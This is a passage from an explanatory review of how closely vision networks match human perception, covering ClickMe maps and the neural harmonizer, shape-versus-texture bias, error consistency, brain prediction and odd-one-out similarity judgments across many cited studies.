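A network with an average correlation of 0.33 therefore scores 50%. The division serves the same purpose as a noise ceiling, and it doesn't change how the networks rank.

### The trade-off

The most aligned network was DenseNet121, a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters) from 2016. Its alignment score was 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, from 2022, was the most accurate at 85.8%, but its alignment score was 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat a control that ignored the photograph and always returned the average human map, which mostly highlights the middle of the picture.

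Fel and colleagues drew the trade-off as a frontier, the highest alignment that any network reached at a given accuracy. Above DenseNet121's accuracy, the frontier falls as accuracy rises. The frontier tracks only the most aligned network at each accuracy, so one network can still be both more accurate and more aligned than another. The same pattern appeared with Clicktionary's maps of 200 other images. It also held when they shrank the ClickMe maps by factors of 4 and 16, so pixel-level noise in the gradients doesn't explain it.

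People mostly selected parts of the object, while the networks gave more weight to its surroundings. Fel and colleagues consider two explanations. The best networks may have surpassed people at the task and found useful features that people miss, or they may exploit shortcuts, regularities that predict ImageNet's labels but have little to do with the object. Many of those labels are wrong or doubtful, so we can't tell from a higher score which explanation is right.

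### How people and networks use the features

Two observers could agree on where the important parts are but use them differently. To test this, Fel and colleagues recruited 199 people for another rapid animal-detection task, with 100 pictures of animals and 100 of other things. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of the region that Clicktionary players had marked, on a scrambled background. The networks classified the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if its top category was an animal. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of the region visible, scaled each curve by that observer's best performance, and measured the gap between each network's curve and the human curve.

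Again, more accurate networks tended to be less like people. BagNet33 was the closest match, although it and ConvNeXt had both scored only 22% on the ClickMe maps. Across the ordinary networks, alignment on ClickMe correlated 0.77 with alignment on Clicktionary and 0.51 with alignment on the animal task. The correlation between Clicktionary and the animal task was 0.21 and not significant. All three tests show a trade-off between accuracy and human alignment, but their rankings of the most human-like networks differ somewhat.

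### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then tried to make networks more aligned without making them less accurate. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a training image with a ClickMe map, it works as follows:

1. The network classifies the image, and the usual cross-entropy loss penalises it for giving the correct category a low probability.
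2. A backward pass produces the network's feature-importance map.
3. The method blurs and shrinks the network's map and the human map several times, which gives a stack of coarser and coarser versions called a Gaussian pyramid.
4. At each scale, it subtracts each map's mean, divides by its standard deviation and sets negative values to zero.
5. It adds the remaining differences between the two maps to the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

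In symbols, with $P_i$ for the map at scale $i$, $z$ for the standardisation and $+$ for the removal of negative values, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert z(P_i(\phi_{\text{net}}))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi_{\text{human}}))^{+}\big\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

The last term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_j$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the added terms count.

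The maps are compared at several scales because players painted with broad strokes, which makes the human data inaccurate at the level of single pixels. If a player painted a dog's face, a network that emphasises the face matches well at a coarse scale even if the maps differ in detail. Standardising the maps makes them comparable, since gradients and click frequencies have different units. Removing negative values restricts the comparison to the areas that each map marks as more important than average. For images without a ClickMe map, training uses only the ordinary loss terms.

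The researchers trained four networks this way. One was a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but barely more accurate. Fel and colleagues checked that, without the harmonizer, their training settings did no more than match the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16. They describe no such check for the ViT, so the settings may account for some of its gain in accuracy.

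The trade-off therefore comes from the usual training recipe and is avoidable. Training on labels alone rewards any feature that predicts the label, including ones that people don't use. Adding human maps to the training of the same architectures moved them beyond the frontier in both accuracy and alignment with the ClickMe maps. The harmonized networks, especially the ViT, also used features more as people do in the animal task, which the extra loss term does not target. This is some of the best evidence so far that raising alignment can improve a model, though it comes from four networks of modest size. AligNet, a later method, adds human data through similarity judgments instead of maps.

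### Doubts about gradient maps

A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to an image, so it can miss features that matter to a decision. If a dog's ears and its snout are each enough for a confident answer, slightly altering either one barely affects the output. The gradient can therefore be close to zero on both, even though covering both would change the answer. The harmonizer also trains gradients directly, so a network could in principle learn human-looking gradients without depending on the features that people use.

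One result from Fel and colleagues gives some support to this worry. They computed another kind of map for the ViT, which estimates how its attention spreads over the picture. This map's correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 without the harmonizer and 0.38 with it, so someone who looked only at attention would have seen no improvement, even though the gradient maps changed a lot. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changes how a ViT turns visual information into decisions, not where it directs its attention. The animal task supports their conclusion because it measures the model's answers without using gradients.

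*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the ClickMe score agrees with other measures of human-likeness. Across 42 networks, it did not correlate significantly with any of them, including error consistency, agreement with people's odd-one-out choices and prediction of brain activity. The study used a strict significance threshold because it made many comparisons, so a correlation across 42 networks had to be about 0.5 to pass. Weaker correlations may therefore exist, but a network's ClickMe score is a poor predictor of its results on other alignment tests.

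### Predicting the inferotemporal cortex

The same group next studied the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain important for recognising objects. Earlier work had found that more accurate networks predicted its activity better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that this was no longer true. The study used recordings from two monkeys that each looked at 14 photographs. The monkeys fixed their gaze on many points in each photograph, so the recordings show which parts of it made the neurons respond.

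For each of 135 networks, the researchers fitted a linear mapping from a layer's activity to the neurons' activity, then tested it on a photograph left out of the fit. Predictions got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a much larger network with 84.9%. Many of the accurate networks responded to backgrounds, while the neurons responded most to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces. Six harmonized networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network in every set of recordings. This is stronger evidence for the harmonizer than the ClickMe scores, because the harmonizer's training used no brain data.

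The recordings came from neurons that researchers had selected for their response to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces or people. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, but found the same trade-off in three other sets of recordings. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50–60% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) combined these results and added many newer networks. Networks became better at predicting neural responses in the inferotemporal cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best explained about half of the variance. Above that accuracy, prediction got worse. On a corrected version of ImageNet, 111 networks performed at a human level and four did better than people. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted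 the neural responses no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and larger training sets were associated with better prediction. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design or training factors the researchers examined explained the differences in prediction. They conclude that vision scientists should stop waiting for progress in AI to produce better models of the brain and instead train their own, using data and learning principles closer to those of animals.

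The paper also reports that the network most aligned with the ClickMe maps is now a ResNet50 with adversarial training, which explains about half of the variance in the human maps. A gradient measures a network's sensitivity to small changes in pixels, and adversarial training reduces that sensitivity. The high score may partly reflect this effect on gradients rather than a more human strategy.

### Larger studies and newer networks

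Other groups also find that the gains stop, but mostly do not find a decline. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, whereas Linsley and colleagues had compared already trained networks that differed in many ways at once. With larger networks and more training data, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their ability to predict brain activity levelled off.

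Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended this to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. All 168 correlations they calculated between accuracy and brain prediction, one for each combination of brain area and training set, were positive. Among 142 ImageNet networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was 0.67. That range starts well below the 70% at which Linsley and colleagues saw the decline begin, so the overall correlation could be positive even if brain prediction fell among the most accurate networks. But they also tested 12 larger networks, some trained on over two billion images, and these followed the same levelling curve.

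The disagreement may be partly due to how the trend was summarized. Linsley and colleagues fitted their trend lines to the networks with the highest alignment at each accuracy, and that highest alignment can fall even while the average is still rising. A correlation of 0.67 also means that accuracy accounts for only about 45% of the variation in alignment between networks. Some of the rest is noise, but accuracy is too rough a guide to replace measuring alignment directly.

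Gokce and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on brain recordings. On average, the noise-adjusted correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose by only about 0.006, and ImageNet accuracy fell. The harmonizer improved both alignment and accuracy, but adding biological data does not always do so.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels. The average correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses rose from 0.096 for a version with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Training on ordinary photographs also gave a closer match to the brain than training on the same number of satellite or microscope images. The study varied network size and training data instead of ImageNet accuracy, but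 it found no sign that larger networks match the brain less closely.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate question, whether people can understand what a network has learned. The study extracted recurring patterns from the activity of six vision transformers, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. People saw examples of each pattern and were asked to click where it would appear in a new picture. They did best with an ordinary ViT trained on labels, which scored 86, while the four newer networks scored between 71 and 80 despite their higher ImageNet accuracy.

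These scores had almost no correlation (0.14) with how much a network relied on the same regions as people, but a correlation of 0.84 with its agreement with human similarity judgments from THINGS. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only six networks, but they suggest that a network can rely on the same parts of a picture as people and still organise the information in a way that people don't recognise.

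## Shape, texture and the pattern of errors

The ClickMe maps record where the useful parts of a photograph are. A person and a network can both rely on a cat's head, but the person may use its outline and the network its fur. Both give the right answer on ordinary photographs, because things shaped like cats nearly always have cat fur. To find out which cue an observer uses, researchers have to make images in which the cues conflict or one is missing. They can then compare people's and networks' mistakes as well as their scores.

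### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. For example, they used a technique called style transfer to give a photograph of a cat the local surface patterns of elephant skin while keeping the cat's outline. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes more of these images, including a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane filled with clock faces.

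People and networks sorted each image into one of 16 everyday categories. People saw it for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing, and then clicked on a category. An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither. The test's main measure, shape bias, uses only the answers that match one of the two:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

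An observer with a shape bias below 50% has a texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues found a large difference between people and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet:

| Observer | Shape choices | Texture choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers built the images only from objects and textures that all four networks had recognised separately, so a network that answered "elephant" had already recognised the cat in the original photograph. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% probability to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. These errors are unlike human ones, since a person who was unsure about a strange grey cat might call it a dog but would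 hardly call it an elephant or a swan.

A network can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture because texture reliably predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks such as BagNet33, which use only small patches of a picture, ignore how the patches fit together, and still classify many photographs correctly. They conclude that a network could in principle solve ImageNet by texture alone, so it has little need to learn outlines as well.

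To test this explanation, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. Shape still predicts the label in these images, but texture does not. A ResNet-50 trained on them made 81% of its choices by shape, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape when the data require it.

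The new network was also more robust to many image distortions, but it got only 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A system that used the network to locate objects in pictures improved from 70.7 to 75.1 on its benchmark. This supports the claim that raising alignment improves models, though the researchers made the network more human-like in only one respect and used no human data. The gain in ImageNet accuracy was small, so the change would be hard to detect from those scores alone.

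### Calculating error consistency

Shape bias can only be measured on specially made images. Error consistency works on any test where an answer is right or wrong, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it as a way to compare networks with people. The calculation starts from the agreement that two observers would reach by accident. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on a share $p_1p_2$ of the images and both wrong on a share $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Error consistency, written $\kappa$ (kappa), is the observed agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

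$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 out of 100 images correctly. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement, meaning the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their actual agreement depends on how many of their ten errors fall on the same images.

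| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

Both observers are 90% accurate in every row. In the third row their errors are unrelated, yet they agree on 82% of the images, which might look like a good match to someone who didn't subtract the expected agreement. *Beyond accuracy* explains the measure's name in the same way. When both observers are nearly always right, the images they both get right reveal little about how their strategies differ, so most of the information comes from the few errors.

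That also makes κ unreliable when errors are rare. In the example, one more shared error raises κ by 0.11. Researchers therefore prefer difficult or distorted images, on which both humans and models make more mistakes.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. If a person is right on 90 of 100 images and a network on 70, κ is only 0.41 even when the network misses every image the person misses. κ also ignores what the wrong answer was. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an elephant, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. A high κ is necessary for two observers to be using the same strategy, but not sufficient, because some images are hard for everyone.

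Even by this lenient standard, *Beyond accuracy* found that convolutional networks agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance. The networks agreed closely with one another, whatever their architecture. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers had modelled on the primate visual system, made much the same errors as a plain ResNet-50. In this case, a more brain-like architecture did not make a network's errors more like people's.

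### Distorted images and the networks of 2021

Within a year, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks, some trained on up to a billion images. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), they collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets remove or replace a cue entirely, as in sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and the cue-conflict images. The other twelve change photographs in other ways, many in steps, for example by reducing contrast, adding noise or rotating the picture.

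The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, although people again had only a brief glimpse of each image. Most of the successful networks had learned from far more data than the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. Noisy Student, which used 300 million additional photographs, had the highest average accuracy at 83%. CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, reached 71%.

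Of the networks, CLIP made errors most like people's, with an average κ of 0.28. If two observers were each 90% correct, as in the example, that value would mean they shared three or four of their ten errors, compared with one by chance. Pairs of people agreed with each other considerably more than any network agreed with them. The networks also continued to agree with one another, even when one had learned from labels and the other without them.

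Noisy Student was well ahead of CLIP on accuracy but behind it on error consistency, which is good evidence that accuracy does not determine alignment. But in many cases, networks trained on ten to a thousand times as much data both made fewer errors and matched people's errors better, and *Partial success* calls its results grounds for cautious optimism. CLIP differed from the other networks in its captions as well as the amount of data, so it's unclear which of the two improved its error consistency.

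### Recognition from the outline alone

Biyu He's group at New York University compared how well people and more than 200 networks could recognise objects from images that contained only some of the usual information about them. This method avoids making cues compete. The study, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, appeared in *iScience* on 17 September 2026.

According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, which comes to five per category. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, names cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob among the objects. The alterations included these three:

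- Plain black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Isolated patterns, such as a patch of fur, kept the texture and removed the outline.
- Many small copies of objects, packed together until they filled the picture, kept the internal details but destroyed the usual overall outline.

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. They consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* adds that networks sometimes mistook the altered pictures for crossword puzzles, probably because "crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's categories and a picture packed with small dark shapes looks somewhat like one. A person who couldn't recognise the object would be unlikely to guess that it was a crossword puzzle.

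The comparison across conditions is the most useful part of this design, because a network could match people's average accuracy by being better at textures and worse at silhouettes, and a single score would hide the difference. The consistent result also makes it unlikely that the weakness is limited to one family of networks. However, the press accounts give only the direction of the gap on silhouettes, not its size. Gaps of two and forty percentage points would both count as doing worse, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a network outdoors in fog.

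Voss presents the weakness as structural and says that more data or larger models would not remove it. But he also says the study's main hypothesis is that networks learn texture first because texture and label occur together so reliably in their training images. If so, the cause lies partly in the data. Testing trained networks can't easily settle this, because networks of very different designs have mostly learned from similar photographs.

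In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) broke the outlines of objects such as bananas and shovels into fragments and tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks could identify each object from 12 categories. People did well even when little of the outline was left, because they join separate fragments into a single contour. Most of the networks barely beat chance, which was about 8%, but those trained on the largest collections, of around five billion images, began to approach human accuracy. This suggests that networks can learn to use outlines through ordinary training, but need far more data than a child would.

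### Training data or architecture

The Stylized-ImageNet result had already suggested that texture bias comes from the training images. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) varied the architecture, the training objective and the data augmentation (random changes made to training images to add variety). Augmentation had a much larger effect than architecture or objective, whose effects were small. Standard training often crops a photograph to a small random piece, and a small piece of a cat shows mostly fur. With larger crops and some blur, noise and colour changes, networks classified images by shape most of the time, even without training on painting-style images.

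The same study trained networks on images in which shape and texture conflicted, and found that they learned to sort by shape at least as easily as by texture. It also found that researchers could read an object's shape out of the internal activity of networks that answered by texture. Such a network represents the shape but gives it little weight in its answer. The cue-conflict test measures behaviour, so it gives only limited evidence about representations. Inferring behaviour from representations can also mislead, because a network that relies on texture can still score well on RSA if the objects with similar textures are also ones that people find similar.

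*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) changed the order of training rather than the amount. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless images, and their vision sharpens over years. The study's training schedule imitates this development. Images early in training contain little fine texture, so a network has to start with coarse shapes. The resulting networks relied on shape more than the other models compared, including large vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) such as ChatGPT-4o, and were trained on a small fraction of the data those models need. They also withstood image corruption and adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks, although the schedule targets neither directly. This fits the claim that alignment predicts several abilities at once, but training on blurred images could plausibly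 help with corrupted ones whether or not it makes a network more human-like.

For comparison, children aged four to six choose shape 88% of the time. The paper reports 20% to 40% for ordinary networks, regardless of their architecture, objective or amount of training data. That generalisation is too broad, because the 2019 augmentation experiments produced networks that mostly chose shape, and CLIP was also much closer to people by 2021. ChatGPT-4o's score is weak evidence of whether vision-language models in late 2026 would choose shape, because it dates from 2024 and much stronger models have replaced it.

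Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias comes from architecture rather than training data. On this view, convolutional networks that process an image in a single forward pass will stay texture-biased whatever they are trained on, because each filter covers only a small area and nothing in the design makes the network relate distant parts of the image. Progress would therefore need architectures that combine information from the whole image. The Stylized-ImageNet result seems to count against this argument, since a ResNet-50 is this kind of network and made 81% of its choices by shape after training on that dataset.

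Shape bias measures how much weight an observer gives to shape relative to texture, not how well it grasps shape. A network could learn to ignore fur and then recognise a cat from the outline of one ear. Its shape bias would be high, but it would still fail if the ear were in the wrong place. Training data clearly changes which cue a network prefers. It is less settled whether data alone can teach a convolutional network how the parts of an object fit together, and fragmented outlines test this better than cue-conflict images do.

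### A challenge to the idea of texture bias

Some researchers think the original test misdescribed what networks do, because it forces a choice between two cues and the texture in a stylised image may be stronger than the shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. The researchers disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They disrupted local shape, such as the curve of an ear, by rotating the pieces of an 8×8 grid. They reduced texture by blurring or smoothing the image, and removed colour by converting it to grey.

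The networks lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so the researchers concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers depended less on local shape.

This method assumes that a given amount of blurring and a given amount of shuffling do comparable damage to an image. If the shuffling does more damage, it will lower accuracy more even for an observer with no preference for shape or texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) tried to correct for this by estimating how much each alteration reduces the differences between categories, then comparing alterations with equal effects. To reduce shape, it warped images with a distorted grid, which left most of the texture intact (about 0.81 on each of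 two measures) but lowered two measures of shape to 0.22 and 0.015. After the correction, five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from reduced texture than from reduced shape, which again points to a greater reliance on texture.

The two studies disagree partly because they use "texture" and "shape" differently. Blurring an image removes fur but also the fine edges of an ear, so what one researcher calls texture overlaps with what another calls local shape. Neither result suggests that these networks rely on the whole outline as people do. "Texture bias" is perhaps best understood as a preference for local information of any kind, which would also explain why the networks struggle with silhouettes and fragmented outlines.

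### Were people and networks tested alike?

A difference in results can come from a difference in the test. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives an example from earlier work by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or shrank photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point, a tiny reduction sharply lowered the share of people who recognised it. The "recognition gap" is the size of this drop, so if 90% recognise the last recognisable piece and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features that the machines of the time did not use.

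But they had chosen the pieces at the point where people fail, and there is no reason to expect machines to fail there too. When *Five Points* used a network to choose pieces at the point where that network fails, it had a large gap too, so the difference between people and machines had come from the choice of images.

The cue-conflict test is less open to this objection, because Geirhos and colleagues chose objects and textures that the networks already recognised, which if anything favoured the networks. Other parts of the comparison are harder to match. The 2018 and 2021 experiments showed people each image only briefly, which was meant to restrict them to a quick first pass through the visual system, roughly what a convolutional network does. Brief viewing also lowers people's accuracy and probably adds careless errors. The finding that networks overtook people on distorted images therefore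 applies to people who saw the images briefly, and a network's κ should be compared with the κ between two people under the same conditions instead of with 1.

Instructions can matter even more. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, people could answer "not clear" when they didn't recognise the object, whereas a standard classifier has to spread its probability over the categories it knows. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), people were told whether to name the shape or the texture, but the networks received only the picture, and the study recorded the probability they assigned to each. When an object's outer contour was the only shape cue, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Five leading networks averaged 35% for shape and 27% for texture.

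The researchers argue that the difference in tasks can't explain this result, because people were more accurate on shape alone than the networks were on both cues together. This argument is convincing for recognition but less so for bias. The formula for shape bias gives similar scores, 56% for the networks and 61% for people, although people could name the shape more than twice as often. The formula leaves out every trial on which the networks recognised neither cue, and people could score on both cues because they had been told which one to look for.

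Even in a perfectly matched test, people and networks would differ in what they had seen before. By adulthood, people have seen thousands of drawings, shadows and silhouettes, while most networks in these studies learned almost entirely from photographs. The augmentation experiments and the five-billion-image networks suggest that some of the gap may reflect this difference in experience rather than a different kind of vision. A current network's errors are equally unlike human ones under either explanation, but the explanation matters more to someone who wants to fix them, because a network's experience is easier to change than its kind of vision.

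## How ready-made vision models score on human similarity, and what the score predicts

Unlike shape bias and error consistency, odd-one-out choices don't depend on the category a network assigns, so researchers can use them to study how it organises objects, including ones it has no label for. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used this method to compare more than 70 existing networks with the THINGS judgments.

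### Making a network choose the odd one out

For each triple of photographs, the researchers took the network's representation of each one and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

The network's odd one out is the photograph left after the two most similar are paired. Its score is the share of triples on which its choice matches that of the person who saw them. The researchers used an early release of THINGS, with 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people. They report a noise ceiling of 67.2% for this dataset, and chance is 33.3%.

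All the networks fell well short of the ceiling. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, matched people's choices on 37.0% of triples. ViT-G/14, an even larger transformer trained on about three billion labelled images, did best at 53.9%, about three-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and these scores was only 0.099. To check whether the odd-one-out format caused this, Muttenthaler and colleagues built triples from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Two pictures came from the same broad group, such as vehicles, and the third from another. On these triples, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. More accurate networks were therefore better at finding the odd one out as defined by the labels, but hardly any better at matching people's choices.

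### Objective and data against architecture and size

The networks differed in many ways, so the most informative comparisons are between those that differ in only one. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives, the quantities that training optimises. The version trained with cosine softmax, which classifies images by the angle between vectors, matched human judgements on 52.8% of triples. The version trained with label smoothing, which slightly softens the labels, matched them on 45.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were nearly the same, at 77.9% and 77.6%.

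Changing the architecture affected accuracy much more than alignment. Inception-V1 and the much larger NASNet-L, trained with the same objective, differed by seven points in accuracy but only about one in alignment. The number of parameters also showed no relationship with alignment.

For networks trained without labels, agreement with people also depended on the training objective. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to match two altered copies of the same photograph and to separate copies of different photographs, agreed with people on about 47% to 48% of triples. SwAV and Barlow Twins, whose objectives do not contrast different photographs in this way, agreed with people on about 42%, despite higher ImageNet accuracy.

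The effect of training data is harder to isolate. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories, scored 44.6%, compared with 38.3% for one trained on the usual 1,000 categories. But networks trained on EcoSet, an image collection designed to match human perception better, were less aligned than ImageNet networks.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, cite several later studies in which the training objective and data often mattered more than architecture or scale once other factors were controlled. It is less certain that size has no effect. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that deeper ResNets and larger Swin Transformers were more aligned with humans than smaller ones. They used different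 pictures, and similarity ratings instead of odd-one-out choices, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### A linear transformation towards human similarity

A network may contain the distinctions that people use but give them the wrong weight. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept each network fixed and learned a square matrix $W$ that stretches, shrinks and mixes the dimensions of its representation. The similarity of two objects then becomes

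$$S_{ij} = (Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j).$$

From these similarities, they calculated the probability of each odd-one-out choice with the same exponential formula that SPoSE uses, and chose the matrix that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p(\text{the person's choice on triple } s) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2.$$

The first part favours matrices that make people's choices probable, and the second penalises large entries. The researchers fitted $W$ on two-thirds of the objects and tested it on the rest, so memorising particular objects could not improve the test result. They discarded any triple that contained objects from both sets.

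| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people | Agreement after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| SwAV (ResNet-50) | ImageNet without labels | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | ImageNet without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
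| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images and captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | three billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

VGG-16 scores more than five points higher than CLIP before the transformation and almost five points lower after it. As with the invented model B, the ranking depends on whether emphasis counts as part of the representation. Compared with VGG-16, CLIP contains more of the information that people use, but its untransformed similarities weight that information in a less human way. Someone who uses CLIP directly to search for similar pictures relies on those untransformed similarities, so CLIP's lower score is more relevant to them.

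The matrices also improved the match with two other sets of human judgments, each from 20 people who had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so the matrices had captured something more general than the habits of people doing the odd-one-out task. After the transformation, accuracy still correlated only weakly with alignment (0.222). Even when the fit is good, a fitted transformation can make the wrong model look best.

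CLIP, similar image-and-caption networks and ViT-G/14 all scored between about 60% and 61.5%, while VICE, an embedding fitted directly to human choices, reaches about 64%. The image-and-caption networks scored much the same despite training on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap. They suggested adding other kinds of supervision while the representation is being learned, which AligNet later did with human similarity judgments. However, VICE's training included judgments about the same objects on which it was tested, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of predicting judgments about unfamiliar objects.

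### Concepts that networks represent poorly

Networks match human judgments much better for some concepts than for others, which the average score does not show. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triples that VICE predicted correctly and sorted them by which of VICE's 45 dimensions best explained why two objects belonged together. Networks represented food and animals well, but had trouble with sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. A crown and a throne look little alike, so a network that mainly compares appearances is unlikely to group them.

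CLIP, its relatives and ViT-G/14 did much better than ImageNet networks on sports and royal objects. But before the transformation, image-and-caption networks were among the worst on vehicles, where the ResNets trained with cosine softmax did best. Even after the transformation, image-and-caption networks did worse than ImageNet networks on outdoor objects and powdery things.

Many errors were also on easy triples, where VICE predicted that almost everyone would agree. Networks trained on ImageNet chose differently from people on 10% to 30% of these triples, while CLIP and ViT-G/14 almost never did. Disagreement between people therefore explains only some of the low scores.

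*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared 45 models on several kinds of grouping, and again found that the training objective determined which kind became human-like. DINOv2, which learns without labels, was best at judging colour similarity but average at choosing the odd one out by meaning. CLIP was best by meaning and unremarkable on colour. On silhouettes, 34 of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four matched people's errors as well as people matched one another's. (The New York University study had found networks worse than people on silhouettes, so the result seems to depend on the models and the test.)

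The same study tested seven open vision-language models. On the odd-one-out task by meaning, none did better than guessing by position. Their image-processing components were better organised than this result suggests, but little of that organisation carried over to their answers.

### Eight categories instead of a thousand

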